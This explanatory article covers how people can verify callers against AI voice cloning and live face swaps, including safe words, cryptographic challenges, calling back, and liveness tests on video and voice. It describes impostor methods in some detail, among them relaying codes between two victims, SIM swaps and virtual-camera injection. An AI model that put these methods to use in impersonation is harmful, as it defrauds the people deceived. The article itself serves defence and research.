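# Live challenges and provenance marks as ways to verify who or what is on a call

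## What a check on a caller has to establish

Caller verification means finding out who or what is on the other end of a phone or video call before acting on what the caller asks. For most of the telephone's history, people did this by recognizing the caller's voice and later, on video, the caller's face. A familiar voice or face is no longer enough, because software can copy a particular person's voice from a short recording and put a false face on live video, and a language model can supply the conversation. The two main alternatives are live challenges, which are requests the caller must answer immediately, and provenance marks, which are information attached to or hidden in a recording that shows where it came from.

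In an ordinary case, a woman answers the phone and hears her grandson say that the police have arrested him. A second man, posing as his lawyer, then asks for bail money within the hour and tells her not to call the parents. Paul Benda, the American Bankers Association's executive for fraud, described this kind of call to a US Senate committee (*Testimony of Paul Benda*, 2026) and argued that voice cloning removes one of the main reasons a victim might have had to doubt it.

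The woman needs answers to four questions, and it is easy to run them together:

- Which person or organisation is this?
- Are they present now, or is she hearing something made earlier?
- Is a human or a machine speaking?
- Is the request honest?

A good answer to one question tells her little about the other three. An old recording of the grandson has his real voice, but he is not on the line. A machine need not be an impostor, meaning a person or AI system that poses as someone or something it is not. Biometric Update's *The agentic caller always rings at scale* describes AI callers that work through a company's phone menu and then hold a full conversation with its staff, some of them on behalf of real customers. The account comes from Reality Defender, a firm that sells detection tools. Honesty is the hardest of the four to test. Benda told the senators about customers whom criminals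 had coached to lie to their own bank about why they were moving money. Such a customer would pass any test of identity, because he or she is the right person, present and human.

### What impostors can do

In July 2026 the FBI warned that criminals fake caller ID, clone voices that can sound nearly identical to the real ones, and generate video to pose as executives and police officers in real-time chats. It advises people to look for distorted hands, odd shadows and a lag in the voice, but also concedes that AI-generated content is often hard to identify. The warning gives no success rates, so it shows that criminals use these methods but not how often they work.

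Holding a conversation no longer requires a person either. Benda described criminal groups that use AI to keep up exchanges with many victims at once, adapting the replies to what each victim says. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) cites ViKing, a research system that connects a language model to speech synthesis and a phone line. In controlled experiments, ViKing got sensitive information out of people at substantial rates.

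The best-known figure for the damage comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. For 2025 the center counted 22,364 complaints involving AI, with losses of $893,346,472, or about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. People over 60 filed 14% of the AI-related complaints and bore 39% of those losses.

| Type of fraud | AI-related losses, 2025 | All reported losses, 2025 | AI-related share |
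|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632.0 million | $8,648.6 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30.3 million | $3,046.6 million | 1.0% |
| Tech or customer support | $19.5 million | $2,134.7 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence or romance | $19.0 million | $929.3 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | $12.6 million | $362.9 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | $7.1 million | $797.9 million | 0.9% |

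These numbers are a poor measure of impostor calls. They include fake profiles, machine-written messages and celebrity videos, which don't involve a live call, while "distress" calls like the grandson's account for only a little over $5 million. They also leave out every victim who never suspected AI. The FBI infers from the gap between the two investment totals that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. The true figure for calls could be well above what the table suggests, but nobody has a sound estimate.

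### Why listening fails

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with a cheap commercial service, using two samples per speaker. In the first experiment, 304 listeners heard two clips back to back and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other a clone of the same speaker, listeners answered "same person" about 80% of the time. The typical listener gave that answer every time for two real clips of one speaker, but only 11% of the time for two different people with similar voices. The 11% rate shows that listeners were not simply agreeing with everything, so the clones did carry the speaker's identity.

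In the second experiment, another 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. Their false accept rate (passing an impostor) was therefore 39%, and their false reject rate (turning away the genuine party) was 33%. If one call in a hundred came from a clone, listeners with these error rates would catch 61 of the 100 clones in 10,000 calls but also accuse about 3,200 genuine callers. Because of these false rejects, fewer than one accusation in fifty would be right.

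The experiment differs from a real call in several ways. The clips were recordings that averaged about five seconds. The listeners did not know the speakers, whereas a grandmother knows her grandson's voice, which might help her. But the listeners gave the task their full attention, which a frightened person on the phone does not. The clones were made no later than early 2025.

In a test closer to a scam, Bhatti and colleagues wrote four fraudulent openings (a bank, a tax office, a lottery and a prize), had both human speakers and AI voices read each one calmly and urgently, and played the 16 clips to 22 listeners. On average, listeners got six right, or 37.5%. The researchers call this worse than chance, but that overstates the result. Listeners could also answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong, so guessing would not yield 50%. Their measure of sensitivity is better evidence.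 It is zero when listeners cannot tell two kinds of sound apart, and theirs was about zero. The sample was small, though. The AI voices were also generic commercial ones that imitated nobody in particular, so the study bears on whether people can hear that a voice is a machine's, not on whether they can recognise a relative.

The listeners took "um", pauses and small stumbles as signs of a human, but the researchers had written these into the script for the AI voices too. The nine of the 22 listeners who had been through a cybersecurity awareness programme did about as badly as the rest. Brief practice does not seem to solve the problem. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, listeners' brain responses to synthetic speech changed after brief training, but they were no better at identifying it. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*,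 listeners consistently tended to label clones as human.

In a follow-up with 30 new listeners, Barrington and colleagues found a median accuracy of 57% for clips of people reading aloud, 77% for unscripted speech and 83% for clips that combined the two. They suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions, which is free to try. But the follow-up was small, its unscripted clips tended to be longer, and the method relies on a weakness in one generation of clones.

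### Challenge and response

The grandmother can instead ask for something that the real grandson has and an impostor lacks, such as a secret word the family has agreed on. But anyone who records the call then has the word too, and can use it next week. Security engineers call this a replay, the reuse of a genuine answer or recording from an earlier occasion. So the grandmother also wants freshness, the assurance that the answer was made now, for this contact.

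The standard way to ensure freshness is to change the question every time. The verifier picks a random number, called a nonce, that it will never use again, and the caller's device must return an answer that depends on both that number and a secret stored in the device. An answer to an earlier number will therefore fail the check.

Digital signatures are the usual tool for this. The device holds a private key that never leaves it, and the device's owner publishes a matching public key. The device can use the private key to sign any message, including a nonce supplied by the other party. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly produce it without the private key.

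An older scheme shows in small numbers how a device can prove that it holds a secret without giving the secret away. The cryptographers Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed it in the 1980s, and Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio explained it in *Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol* (1987). Everyone knows a large number n, the product of two secret primes. The grandson's phone holds a secret s, and the verifier knows only m, the remainder when s² is divided by n. One round goes like this:

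1. The phone picks a random number r and sends t, the remainder of r² divided by n.
2. The verifier sends back 0 or 1, at random.
3. For a 0 the phone answers with r. For a 1 it answers with the remainder of r × s.
4. The verifier squares the answer and compares the remainder with that of t (for a 0) or of t × m (for a 1).

As an example with small numbers, let n = 77 and s = 10, so m = 23. If the phone picks r = 5, it sends t = 25. When the challenge is 1, it replies with 5 × 10 = 50. The square of 50 is 2,500, which leaves a remainder of 36 when divided by 77. The product 25 × 23 = 575 leaves the same remainder, so the phone passes.

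An impostor who doesn't know the secret s can prepare for a challenge of 0 or 1 but not both, because anyone who could answer both correctly could work out s. He passes a round half the time, and passes twenty rounds about once in a million attempts. The verifier learns nothing that would let him pose as the grandson later.

### The relay

Shamir told a newspaper that he could use the scheme in a Mafia-owned store a million times and the owners would still be unable to pose as him. Desmedt and colleagues replied with an attack they named the mafia fraud. A diner is about to pay in a restaurant that belongs to a gang, while another member of the gang is choosing a diamond in a jeweller's shop. The jeweller's equipment sends its challenge to the gang member's fake card, which passes it by radio to the restaurant, where the equipment presents it to the diner's card as its own. The diner's card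 gives the correct answer, which travels back by the same route and convinces the jeweller that the diner is in the shop.

*Secure Implementation of Identification Systems* (Bengio, Brassard and colleagues, 1991), a later paper that Desmedt also co-wrote, compares the trick to a novice playing chess against two grandmasters at once. The novice takes black against the first grandmaster and white against the second, waits for the first to open, and plays the same move on the second board. He then copies the second grandmaster's reply onto the first board, and continues this way to the end. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so unless they draw, the novice wins one of his two games.

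This is a relay, in which an impostor passes a challenge to the real party and hands back the real answer. A nonce does not protect against it, because the answer is fresh. An impostor can reuse a recorded password for as long as it remains valid, but a relay works only during the genuine party's own session because, as Bengio and colleagues noted, the answers are useless afterwards. Many people had suggested that both sides identify themselves, but Bengio and colleagues rejected this because the gang can forward those messages too. Their solution was to shut the card in a metal box that blocks radio signals until the check is over, which has no equivalent on a phone call.

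Relays over the telephone are common and need no special equipment. Benda described callers who pose as a bank's fraud department and ask the customer to read out an authentication code. The real bank has sent the code because the impostor is trying to log in at that moment, and the impostor passes the customer's answer on to the bank.

One defence is for the verifier to contact the counterpart through a separate channel, for example by calling back on a number already known. The verifier has to choose the channel because caller numbers can be faked. In a survey that Benda cited, two large US banks said that 40% of the calls that seemed to come from their numbers were fake. A single gang can also control the text message, the call and the website that appear to confirm one another.

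Even without a relay, a correct answer does not establish who is calling. Bengio and colleagues quoted the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons's remark that such a system is "identifying the key rather than the individual". A thief may have the grandson's phone, or the grandson may have lent it to a friend.

### What a check depends on

The family word and the signed nonce are both secret-based challenges, which the caller answers using something only the real party should have. Even a perfect copy of the grandson's voice doesn't help an impostor pass either one, because the voice does not contain the word or the key. These checks fail when the secret leaks, when the real party hands it over, or when someone relays the answer.

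A performance challenge asks the caller to do something thought hard to fake, such as turning the head or whispering. It needs no preparation, so it works between strangers, but its strength depends entirely on how hard the task is for current software to fake. Many of these challenges are liveness checks, which test whether a real person is in front of the camera or microphone now. An impostor may try to pass one by injection, which means feeding synthetic video or audio into the call in place of the camera or microphone signal. Listening for a cloned voice also depends on the quality of the fake, and the experiments above show how well it has worked.

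A provenance mark applies to a piece of media, not to the live contact that a challenge tests. The mark may be a manifest, which is a signed record of origin and edits attached to a file, or a watermark, which is a hidden signal in the sound or picture that a detector can find. Either can be useful evidence about a recording that someone sends, but neither establishes who is present on a call. If a fraudster plays a genuine, correctly signed recording of the grandson down the line, the record is accurate even though the grandson is not on the call.

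## Safe words, personal questions and calling back

A family safe word is the simplest secret-based challenge to set up. Whoever answers the phone asks for it and sends no money to a caller who cannot give it. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) recommends choosing a safe word, and also hanging up and directly calling the person the caller claims to be. Benda made the same two recommendations to the senators.

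A family can check a caller who claims to be a relative by asking for a safe word, or by hanging up and calling the relative directly. Calling back is the stronger check, but a safe word is quicker and still works when the relative has lost his phone, so a family does best with both.

### Setting up a safe word

A family can settle the arrangement in one conversation.

1. Choose the word. Starling Bank's *Safe Phrases*, part of a British bank's campaign, recommends something simple yet random that the family uses for no other password. It should also be a word that would not come up by chance. One editor quoted in Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* was still looking for one, because for each suggestion her partner imagined hostage-takers saying it without knowing what it meant.
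2. Share it in person. Age UK's *AI scams* warns against sending it by text, and with good reason, since a text stays on both phones and in their backups. Starling Bank allows a copy on paper but nothing digital, while the National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word* allows an encrypted password manager. Either will do, because the likely thief is online and not in the house.
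3. Decide who asks. The safest rule is that the person who received the call asks and the person who placed it answers. Nobody gives the word to someone who has called them. The FBI and Starling Bank leave this point open, and it matters a good deal.
4. Practise. Hany Farid, one of the researchers behind the voice-clone experiments described earlier, told Scientific American that he and his wife quiz each other every so often, because people forget a word they rarely use.
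5. Decide what happens when the caller cannot give the word. The person who asked ends the call, sends nothing, and rings the relative on a number from the address book. A forgotten word gets the same treatment as a wrong one. The person who asked should not offer hints, and the Surrey Police and Crime Commissioner's *Question EVERYTHING* warns people never to prompt a caller with personal information.
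6. Replace the word from time to time, and at once if an outsider may have heard it. The National Cybersecurity Alliance adds that a family should change the word if anyone posts even a hint of it online. By that rule at least two of the Scientific American editors needed new words as soon as the article came out, since one described his as a pet name and another traced hers to a story from her father's childhood.

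### How hard the word is to guess

A safe word's protection depends on how the family picks it. Suppose they roll five dice and look up the result in a list with one word for each of the 6⁵ = 7,776 possible outcomes. An impostor who has the list but did not see the dice has a 1 in 7,776 chance of guessing the word on the first try, and about a 0.04% chance with three guesses. Two words picked this way give 60,466,176 combinations, which reduces the chance with three guesses to about 1 in 20 million.

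One random word is enough for a phone call, because the person who asked for it hears every wrong guess and can hang up. Computer passwords have to be longer because a thief with a stolen password file can try billions of guesses unnoticed. If a family allows one guess instead of three, the impostor's chance of guessing the word falls to 0.013%.

A safe word with personal meaning is much weaker than a randomly drawn one. Benda described how criminals gather information from social media, obituaries, data brokers and breached accounts, so a caller may know the names of relatives or the details of a recent trip. Suppose an impostor narrows the word down to ten equally likely candidates, such as the names of the dog, the football team and recent holiday destinations. Three guesses will then succeed 30% of the time. If he tries 1,000 families, he can expect to get past about 300, compared with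 fewer than one if the words were randomly drawn.

Privacy settings are only a partial remedy. AARP's *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud* (2026) reports that 13% of 1,696 US adults surveyed said they accept social media friend requests from people they do not know.

### Questions and rotating codes

A family without a safe word can still check a caller by asking about a shared memory. This needs no preparation, and the person who answers can think of a new question for each call, so an impostor gains little from having heard an earlier answer. In 2024, a Ferrari manager used a personal question to expose a caller posing as the company's chief executive.

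The question has to call for exact details, as the Surrey commissioner advises, because anyone can answer a vague one, such as whether last Christmas was lovely. The answer also has to be something nobody has posted online. About half of AARP's respondents take online quizzes or surveys, or download free apps, on social media, and AARP warns that criminals can use the responses to answer security questions.

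Real relatives also get these questions wrong. Tanya Lewis, another Scientific American editor, suggested a question and answer to her family, but somebody immediately typed the answer into a group text, so they needed a new one. The family then traded memories and found that some of them did not know the answers. On a real emergency call, a relative who did not know the answer would be a false reject, and fear would make mistakes more likely.

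Ben Guarino, a third editor, set up a rotating code with his brother. Both phones hold the same secret in an authenticator app, which combines it with the time to produce a six-digit number, typically a new one every 30 seconds. One brother asks, "Hey, buddy, what's your number?" The other reads out the first three digits, and the one who asked replies with the last three, so each shows the other that he has the code. Unlike a fixed word, the code soon expires.

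| | Random word | Shared-memory question | Rotating code, split in half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | One conversation | None | An app on both phones |
| Chance that three guesses succeed | 0.04% | Depends on what is public (30% with ten equally likely candidates) | 0.3% |
| Once an impostor has heard the answer | Useless until the family changes it | Ask something else | Expires within about 30 seconds |
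| Relative calling from a borrowed phone | Works | Works | Fails |
| Live relay | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Three digits are about eight times easier to guess than a random word from the list, though the chance, 0.3%, is still low. A more serious drawback is that the code doesn't work from a borrowed phone. A grandson who really has been arrested will probably call from a police station without his own phone, and impostors often explain a strange number by saying their phone is lost or broken. For most families, a random word is the better choice, with a personal question as a backup. The code suits people who always have their phones with them and are willing to set it up.

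### How impostors get past the word

The most common failure is probably that nobody asks the caller to prove who they are. Jennifer DeStefano, a mother from Scottsdale, Arizona, described such a call at the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023) hearing. On a Friday that January, she answered a call from an unknown number and heard what she took to be her 15-year-old daughter Brie, sobbing that bad men had her. A man then took over the call, threatened the girl and demanded $1 million, which he later lowered to $50,000 in cash. According to Courthouse News, DeStefano was to bring the money herself, in a van, with a bag over her head.

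A parent nearby called 911 and reported that the operators knew of a scam in which AI copies a relative's voice. DeStefano thought the sobs were her daughter's and testified, "I didn't believe this was a scam," as quoted in The Daily Wire's *Mom Tells Senate Terrifying Story Of Ransom Plot Using AI*. Another mother helped her reach her husband, who found Brie safe in bed. DeStefano paid nothing. Gizmodo's *Mom Recounts ‘Terrorizing’ Deepfake Kidnapping Scam in Gripping Testimony* reports that the police called it a prank call.

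This is one victim's account, and the press reports of it mention no recording of the call. The conclusion that the voice was cloned is therefore an inference from how it sounded, and a sobbing accomplice might also have fooled a terrified parent. The case still suggests that a panicked parent might not think to ask for a safe word. A bystander told DeStefano during the call what was happening, and she did not believe it. In her written testimony, quoted in Scientific American, she asked the senators how often they had stopped a loved one in despair to check who it was, and answered "more than likely, never".

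The call also left little time to ask for a safe word, because the "daughter" was on the line for only a few seconds before the man took over. WeLiveSecurity, a site run by the security company ESET, describes this as a method in which scammers play the cloned voice in short bursts and mix in sobbing and background noise. If the parent asks for the word, a fake kidnapper can refuse to pass the question on, but a real one might refuse as well, so a missing word is weaker evidence of a scam here than on an ordinary call. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025) advises agreeing on a code word, but also always trying to contact the loved one before considering a ransom payment.

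DeStefano's account suggests that a safe word could also confirm a genuine caller's identity. Once she had her daughter on the phone, she asked over and over whether it was really Brie, which a safe word would have answered right away.

An impostor can also pose as the person entitled to ask for the safe word. He calls the grandson in a copy of the grandmother's voice, says she has just had a frightening call, and asks for the word to check that she has the right person. A grandson who has practised only giving the word will give it, so nobody should give the word to someone who has called them. A two-part phrase helps somewhat, because the caller has to ask the right question before the grandson replies. But the impostor can learn the question by calling the grandmother first and letting her challenge him.

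A family may not find out that an impostor has learned its safe word. A grandmother might blurt it out ("Are you going to say marmalade?"), or someone might overhear it on a genuine call. The risk grows with the number of people who know the word. If, for illustration, each person had a 5% chance of letting it slip in a given year, a word shared by four people would leak in about 19% of years and one shared by ten in about 40%. The National Cybersecurity Alliance recommends separate words for separate groups, so that a leak at work doesn't expose the family.

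The rotating code and the fresh question survive an earlier leak, but an impostor can relay them. With Guarino's code the attack would go like this:

1. The impostor calls the grandmother in the grandson's voice and asks for bail money.
2. She asks for his number, meaning the first three digits.
3. An accomplice, or an AI system on a second line, calls the real grandson in the grandmother's voice and asks him the same thing.
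4. The grandson reads out three correct digits, and the impostor repeats them to the grandmother.
5. She replies with the last three, which the accomplice repeats to the grandson.

Both of them believe that they have checked each other. The impostor needs two cloned voices and two simultaneous calls, which is more effort than he has to make while most families don't check callers at all. If the family uses a fixed word, the calls don't need to overlap, because he can get the word from the grandson on Monday and use it on the grandmother on Friday. The rule about who answers stops the attack at step 4, if the grandson remembers it when his grandmother's voice sounds upset.

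### Why calling back works

Calling back on a known number does not depend on the grandson's memory of any rule. The grandmother does the following:

1. She hangs up, whatever the caller says about staying on the line.
2. She finds her grandson's number in her own address book.
3. She calls it, and the phone network connects her to the grandson's phone.
4. She asks whether he called her and whether he needs help.

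The impostor is not part of the call she has just placed, so he has nothing to relay. Faking caller ID does not help him either, because it changes the number on her screen, not where her call to that number goes. If he is still talking to the real grandson on another line, she may get a busy signal, but she will not reach the impostor.

Her question also needs no secret answer, because the grandson only has to say that he is at home. Calling back is therefore useful when the family has arranged nothing in advance, and it is essentially how DeStefano's ordeal ended.

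When a caller claims to be from a bank or the police, Age UK also advises waiting a few minutes before ringing back. On some landlines, a call can stay connected briefly after the recipient hangs up. A criminal who stays on the line can play a dial tone and then pretend to answer the next call. Using a different phone also avoids the problem.

### Where calling back fails

The easiest mistake when calling back is to use a number that the caller supplied. The grandmother's caller may happily let her check, and give her the "lawyer's" direct line. Benda advises ignoring any number, link or website that comes from the caller, and calling a bank on the number printed on the card or statement. That is a little safer than the FBI's suggestion to research the organisation's contact details, because a search may turn up details that belong to the criminals. In Britain, people can dial 159 to reach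 most banks.

A SIM swap is more serious. The criminal persuades or bribes a phone company to move the grandson's number to a SIM card that the criminal controls. Calls to that number then reach the criminal, who can answer in the grandson's cloned voice. Call forwarding has the same effect, and a criminal can set it up by getting into the grandson's phone account or tricking him into dialling a forwarding code. The grandson will probably notice a SIM swap before long because it cuts off his service, but he may not notice forwarding because he can still make calls as usual.

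Both attacks require the criminal to target the grandson before calling the grandmother, an effort that is more plausible for a large theft than a small one. Neither attack gives him the safe word, so a grandmother who calls back and asks for it would catch an impostor who had taken over the number, unless he had also obtained the word. She can also try to reach her grandson another way, as Starling Bank suggests. A call through a messaging app bypasses the phone company's call forwarding, though a criminal who has swapped the SIM may be able to take over the app account too.

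The most common problem is probably that the relative does not answer. WeLiveSecurity notes that scammers may watch social media for a good moment to strike, such as when the supposed victim is abroad and not checking the phone. An unanswered call is not evidence for the caller's story, although it will feel like it. KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, reported the FBI's advice to try reaching the relative through other family members, and DeStefano got her answer from her husband before she had spoken to her daughter. A family can write down two or three other people to call instead, ideally people who are often with the relative.

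If the story is an arrest, the grandmother can look up the police station and call it. Otherwise, it is sensible for her to pay nothing until somebody she knows has reached the grandson. A real bail payment can usually wait that long, and the delay itself helps because, as Benda told the senators, pausing interrupts the criminal's script.

### How many families have a word

Few people have a family safe word, as far as anyone has measured. The security company Malwarebytes surveyed 1,500 adults in the US, the UK, Germany, Austria and Switzerland in March 2026. *Face Value* (Malwarebytes, 2026), the web page for the survey, reports that 81% of respondents worry about someone stealing their family's likeness and 18% have created a family code word. The press release (Malwarebytes, 2026) gives 13% for the same question. Malwarebytes sells scam detection and has an interest in showing a large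 gap between worry and action, but most people would still lack a code word unless the figures were off by a wide margin.

For Starling Bank's *AI voice cloning scams could catch millions out* (2024), a polling firm questioned 3,010 UK adults in August 2024. It found that 46% had never heard of voice-cloning scams and that 8% would send whatever a friend or relative asked for even if the call seemed strange. A safe word would do little for that 8%, who would pay despite their doubts. The survey results do not include how many people had a safe word.

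The survey's most quoted result, that 28% of UK adults think they were the target of a voice-cloning scam in the previous year, deserves less weight than it gets. People cannot reliably tell a cloned voice from a real one, so they cannot reliably count the cloned calls they have received. Starling Bank's own campaign page also mentions that its customers had not reported voice cloning as a problem. The same caution applies to the 16% of Malwarebytes' respondents who said they had received a call in the cloned voice of someone they knew.

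None of these surveys shows whether a safe word works when someone needs it. The FBI, the American Bankers Association, Starling Bank, Age UK and the National Cybersecurity Alliance all recommend one, but none of them cites a controlled trial in which people under pressure had to remember to ask for it. The case for safe words is based on individual stories and on reasoning about what an impostor can know, which is sound as far as it goes. A useful trial would recruit volunteers who agree to receive a realistic distress call at some point in the following months, give half of the families a safe word, and count how many people asked for it and how many agreed to pay. Farid, who likes the idea of a code word, told Scientific American that it is hard to subvert, assuming people have "the clarity of mind to remember to ask".

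## Liveness tests on video and voice calls

Banks that open accounts by video and companies that interview strangers for jobs share no safe word with the person on the call and have no trusted number to call back, but they can ask the person to turn their head, put a hand over their mouth or whisper a sentence. Performance challenges like these still expose many of the face-swap and voice-cloning tools that anyone can download. They also reject many genuine people, and the task that worked best in 2022 now seems to work badly against at least one popular tool.

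### How software fakes a face or a voice live

Mittal, Hegde and Memon (2022), in *GOTCHA*, broke a live face swap down into steps that the software repeats for every frame of video:

1. One network finds the face in the webcam picture, and another marks key points on it, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth.
2. The software rotates and scales the face to a standard position.
3. The face-swapper, a network that has learned to draw the target's face, draws it with the impostor's expression and pose.
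4. In some tools, a segmentation step separates the face from anything in front of it, such as a hand.
5. The software returns the new face to the original angle, blends its edges into the impostor's head and matches the skin colour.
6. It sends the finished frame to a virtual camera, a program that video-call software treats as an ordinary webcam.

A video call needs about 15 frames a second. DeepFaceLab, one of the tools in the study, produced 1.2 on an eight-core processor and 23.5 with a gaming graphics card added.

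Each step of a face swap works well only on pictures similar to those the software learned from. Most training pictures show the face from the front, so a sharp turn of the head is harder to swap. To test this, Mittal and colleagues trained copies of one face-swapper, each on video of a head moving in a single direction. Those copies did poorly on other directions, while a copy trained on all of them did well on each. If the tool has no segmentation step, it paints the new face over a hand held in front of the face, and the hand seems to vanish. A sudden flash disrupts the colour matching and can leave a visible border around the face.

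Voice conversion, which changes the speaker's voice but keeps the words, works in much the same way on short slices of sound. *Zero-VC* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that processes 20 milliseconds of speech at a time. One network extracts the words and intonation, and another turns a short recording of the target into a description of their voice. A third combines the two into 20 milliseconds of speech in the target's voice, using only what the impostor has already said.

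Whispering is hard to convert because the vocal cords barely vibrate, which leaves almost no pitch, and because voice converters are trained mainly on ordinary speech. Singing and high-pitched speech can fall outside the range of the training recordings.

In a live face swap, the impostor nods when the verifier asks for a nod, and the software copies it onto the fake face. A check that looks only for the requested movement therefore stops a prerecorded video but not a live swap. *Seeing is living?*, a 2022 study that Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) cite in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, demonstrated this weakness in commercial face checks. A gesture is useful against a live swap only if it visibly distorts the picture or slows the response.

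### Fakes held up to the camera and fakes that replace it

An impostor can hold a photo, a mask or another screen up to a real camera, which testers call a presentation attack. In an injection attack, he replaces the camera's feed. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes two ways to do this with virtual camera software. The impostor can feed in prepared pictures or video of the real customer and adjust them during the session, or he can film himself with a real camera and have a face-swap program alter the video before it reaches the call. Injected video doesn't show the paper edges or screen glare that can reveal a presentation attack.

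Passive analysis examines the picture or sound for traces of forgery while the user does nothing special. An active challenge asks the user to do something, and a system can run passive analysis on the result. Two standard error rates describe how well either kind of check works:

- **APCER** (attack presentation classification error rate) is the share of attacks that the check passes as genuine, a false accept rate for fakes.
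- **BPCER** (bona fide presentation classification error rate) is the share of genuine users that the check refuses, which is its false reject rate.

Both rates depend on how strict the verifier chooses to be. A third measure, the AUC (area under the curve), doesn't depend on that choice. If the software gives every session a suspicion score, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine session. It is 0.5 if the scores are random and 1 if every attack scores higher than every genuine session. A bank can't work out from the AUC how many customers it will turn away, because that depends on where it sets the cut-off.

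Passive analysis needs no effort from the user but can fail badly on unfamiliar fakes. Drtil's *Detection of Facial Deepfakes Using Interactive Liveness Tests* cites a detector whose AUC fell from 0.994 on the kind of fake it was trained on to 0.491 on another kind.

Official tests have mostly dealt with presentation attacks. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's rules for identity services, require remote face checks to accept fewer than 7% of such attacks. They refer testers to ISO/IEC 30107-3, which does not cover injection through a virtual camera, but this revision adds separate controls for injection and deepfakes. ISO's standard for testing injection defences, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, is still a working draft. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that laboratories have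 begun to use a European standard in the meantime and that the ISO standard should follow in 2027.

For one round of tests on commercial products, the US Department of Homeland Security set a benchmark of under 3% for each error rate and under 30 seconds for an active check, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that the round involved 660 people. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers a later round, in which results varied widely across six active and 12 passive systems. Paravision, which sells one of the passive systems, says that only its own product and one active system met every threshold. It also says that its product took 2.3 seconds and the best active system took 23. Because these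 rounds tested presentation attacks, a good result is weak evidence that a product can detect a face swap that comes through a virtual camera.

### GOTCHA and the early gesture tests

For GOTCHA, 47 people recorded themselves doing eight tasks, including turning the head, covering the face with a hand, pressing a finger into the cheek and lighting the face with a flash. The researchers then made fakes with three tools of that period. They paired each participant as a target with every other participant as an impostor, which gave 2,162 pairs for each tool and more than 55,000 fake videos.

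Software checked whether each fake showed the requested action. The two face-swap tools reproduced the head movement about 98% of the time but managed the hand over the face only 6% to 11% of the time. Ratings by 43 people on a sample of the videos separated fakes from real videos with an AUC of 0.886, while the researchers' scoring software reached 0.801. Two existing deepfake detectors scored 0.50 and 0.54, close to guessing, on the same videos. People and software ranked the types of task in the same order, with covering the face as the most revealing and the flash as the least.

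Mittal and colleagues also tried to beat their own tests. They trained DeepFaceLab for about three weeks on varied footage of its targets and added a segmentation step. The improved fake handled the tasks much better, especially covering the face. A sequence of four tasks still raised its average "looks fake" score to nearly 90%, above the raters' cut-off of 37%. The experiment covered ten identities. The attack needed plenty of footage of each target, which in 2022 mostly limited it to celebrities.

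### Whispering, singing and other voice tasks

*Deepfake CAPTCHA* (Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues, 2023) applied live challenges to voice calls. Its system, D-CAPTCHA, asked callers to make sounds that a voice converter can't produce and detected fakes with 91% to 100% accuracy, depending on the task.

*PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test. A hundred people made 18,600 recordings of themselves reading sentences, both normally and while doing one of 20 tasks. The researchers used FreeVC, a freely available voice converter, to turn these into 1.6 million fakes. Software then scored each clip on whether the speaker had done the task, how many words were lost and how natural the voice sounded. The table gives the software's AUC and, for tasks the researchers later tested with listeners, the listeners' unaided accuracy.

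| Task | Software, AUC | Listeners, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 0.56 | 52.2% |
| Whispering | 0.92 | 69.6% |
| Cupping a hand over the mouth | 0.97 | 84.9% |
| Speaking foreign words | 0.97 | 58.5% |
| Talking over instrumental music | 0.98 | 89.2% |
| Singing | 0.70 | not among the ten tasks kept |
| Clapping while speaking | 0.51 | not among the ten tasks kept |

Whispering worked well as a challenge but singing did not, although both seem hard to fake. Six of D-CAPTCHA's nine tasks also failed against FreeVC, a voice converter released the same year as the D-CAPTCHA paper. Yasur and colleagues had tested the tasks on an older converter.

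To see whether software could help people spot fakes, the researchers played 91 listeners a set of deliberately difficult clips, half of them fake. Across ordinary speech and the ten best tasks, the listeners were right 72.6% of the time on their own and 79.4% of the time when they could change their answer after seeing the software's verdict. Listeners who were wrong changed their answer in 45% of the cases where the software was right, but listeners who were right changed theirs in 30% of the cases where the software was wrong. Explaining the software's verdict made no significant difference.

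The researchers then let the software overrule a listener whenever it was more confident. At the setting they highlight, the software made 44% of the decisions and accuracy rose to 84.5%. The software alone scored 87.7%, so people made the result worse in this test, although the researchers present it as evidence that people and machines complement each other. There may still be good reasons to keep a person in charge, since a bank cannot easily recover a genuine call that software has cut off.

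Listeners heard recordings and not phone calls, and the researchers didn't test commercial cloning services.

### The Brno sessions

Firc and colleagues, at Brno University of Technology, ran a newer test with live video. Six volunteers each recorded six genuine sessions and 12 attacks, for a total of 108 recordings. In half of the attacks, the volunteer used DeepFaceLive, which runs a model trained for one face. In the other half, they used FaceFusion, which worked from four photos in this study. Both tools fed a virtual camera. The attacks covered 24 borrowed identities, each of the same gender and broad ethnic group as the volunteer, because a mismatch makes a swap easier to spot.

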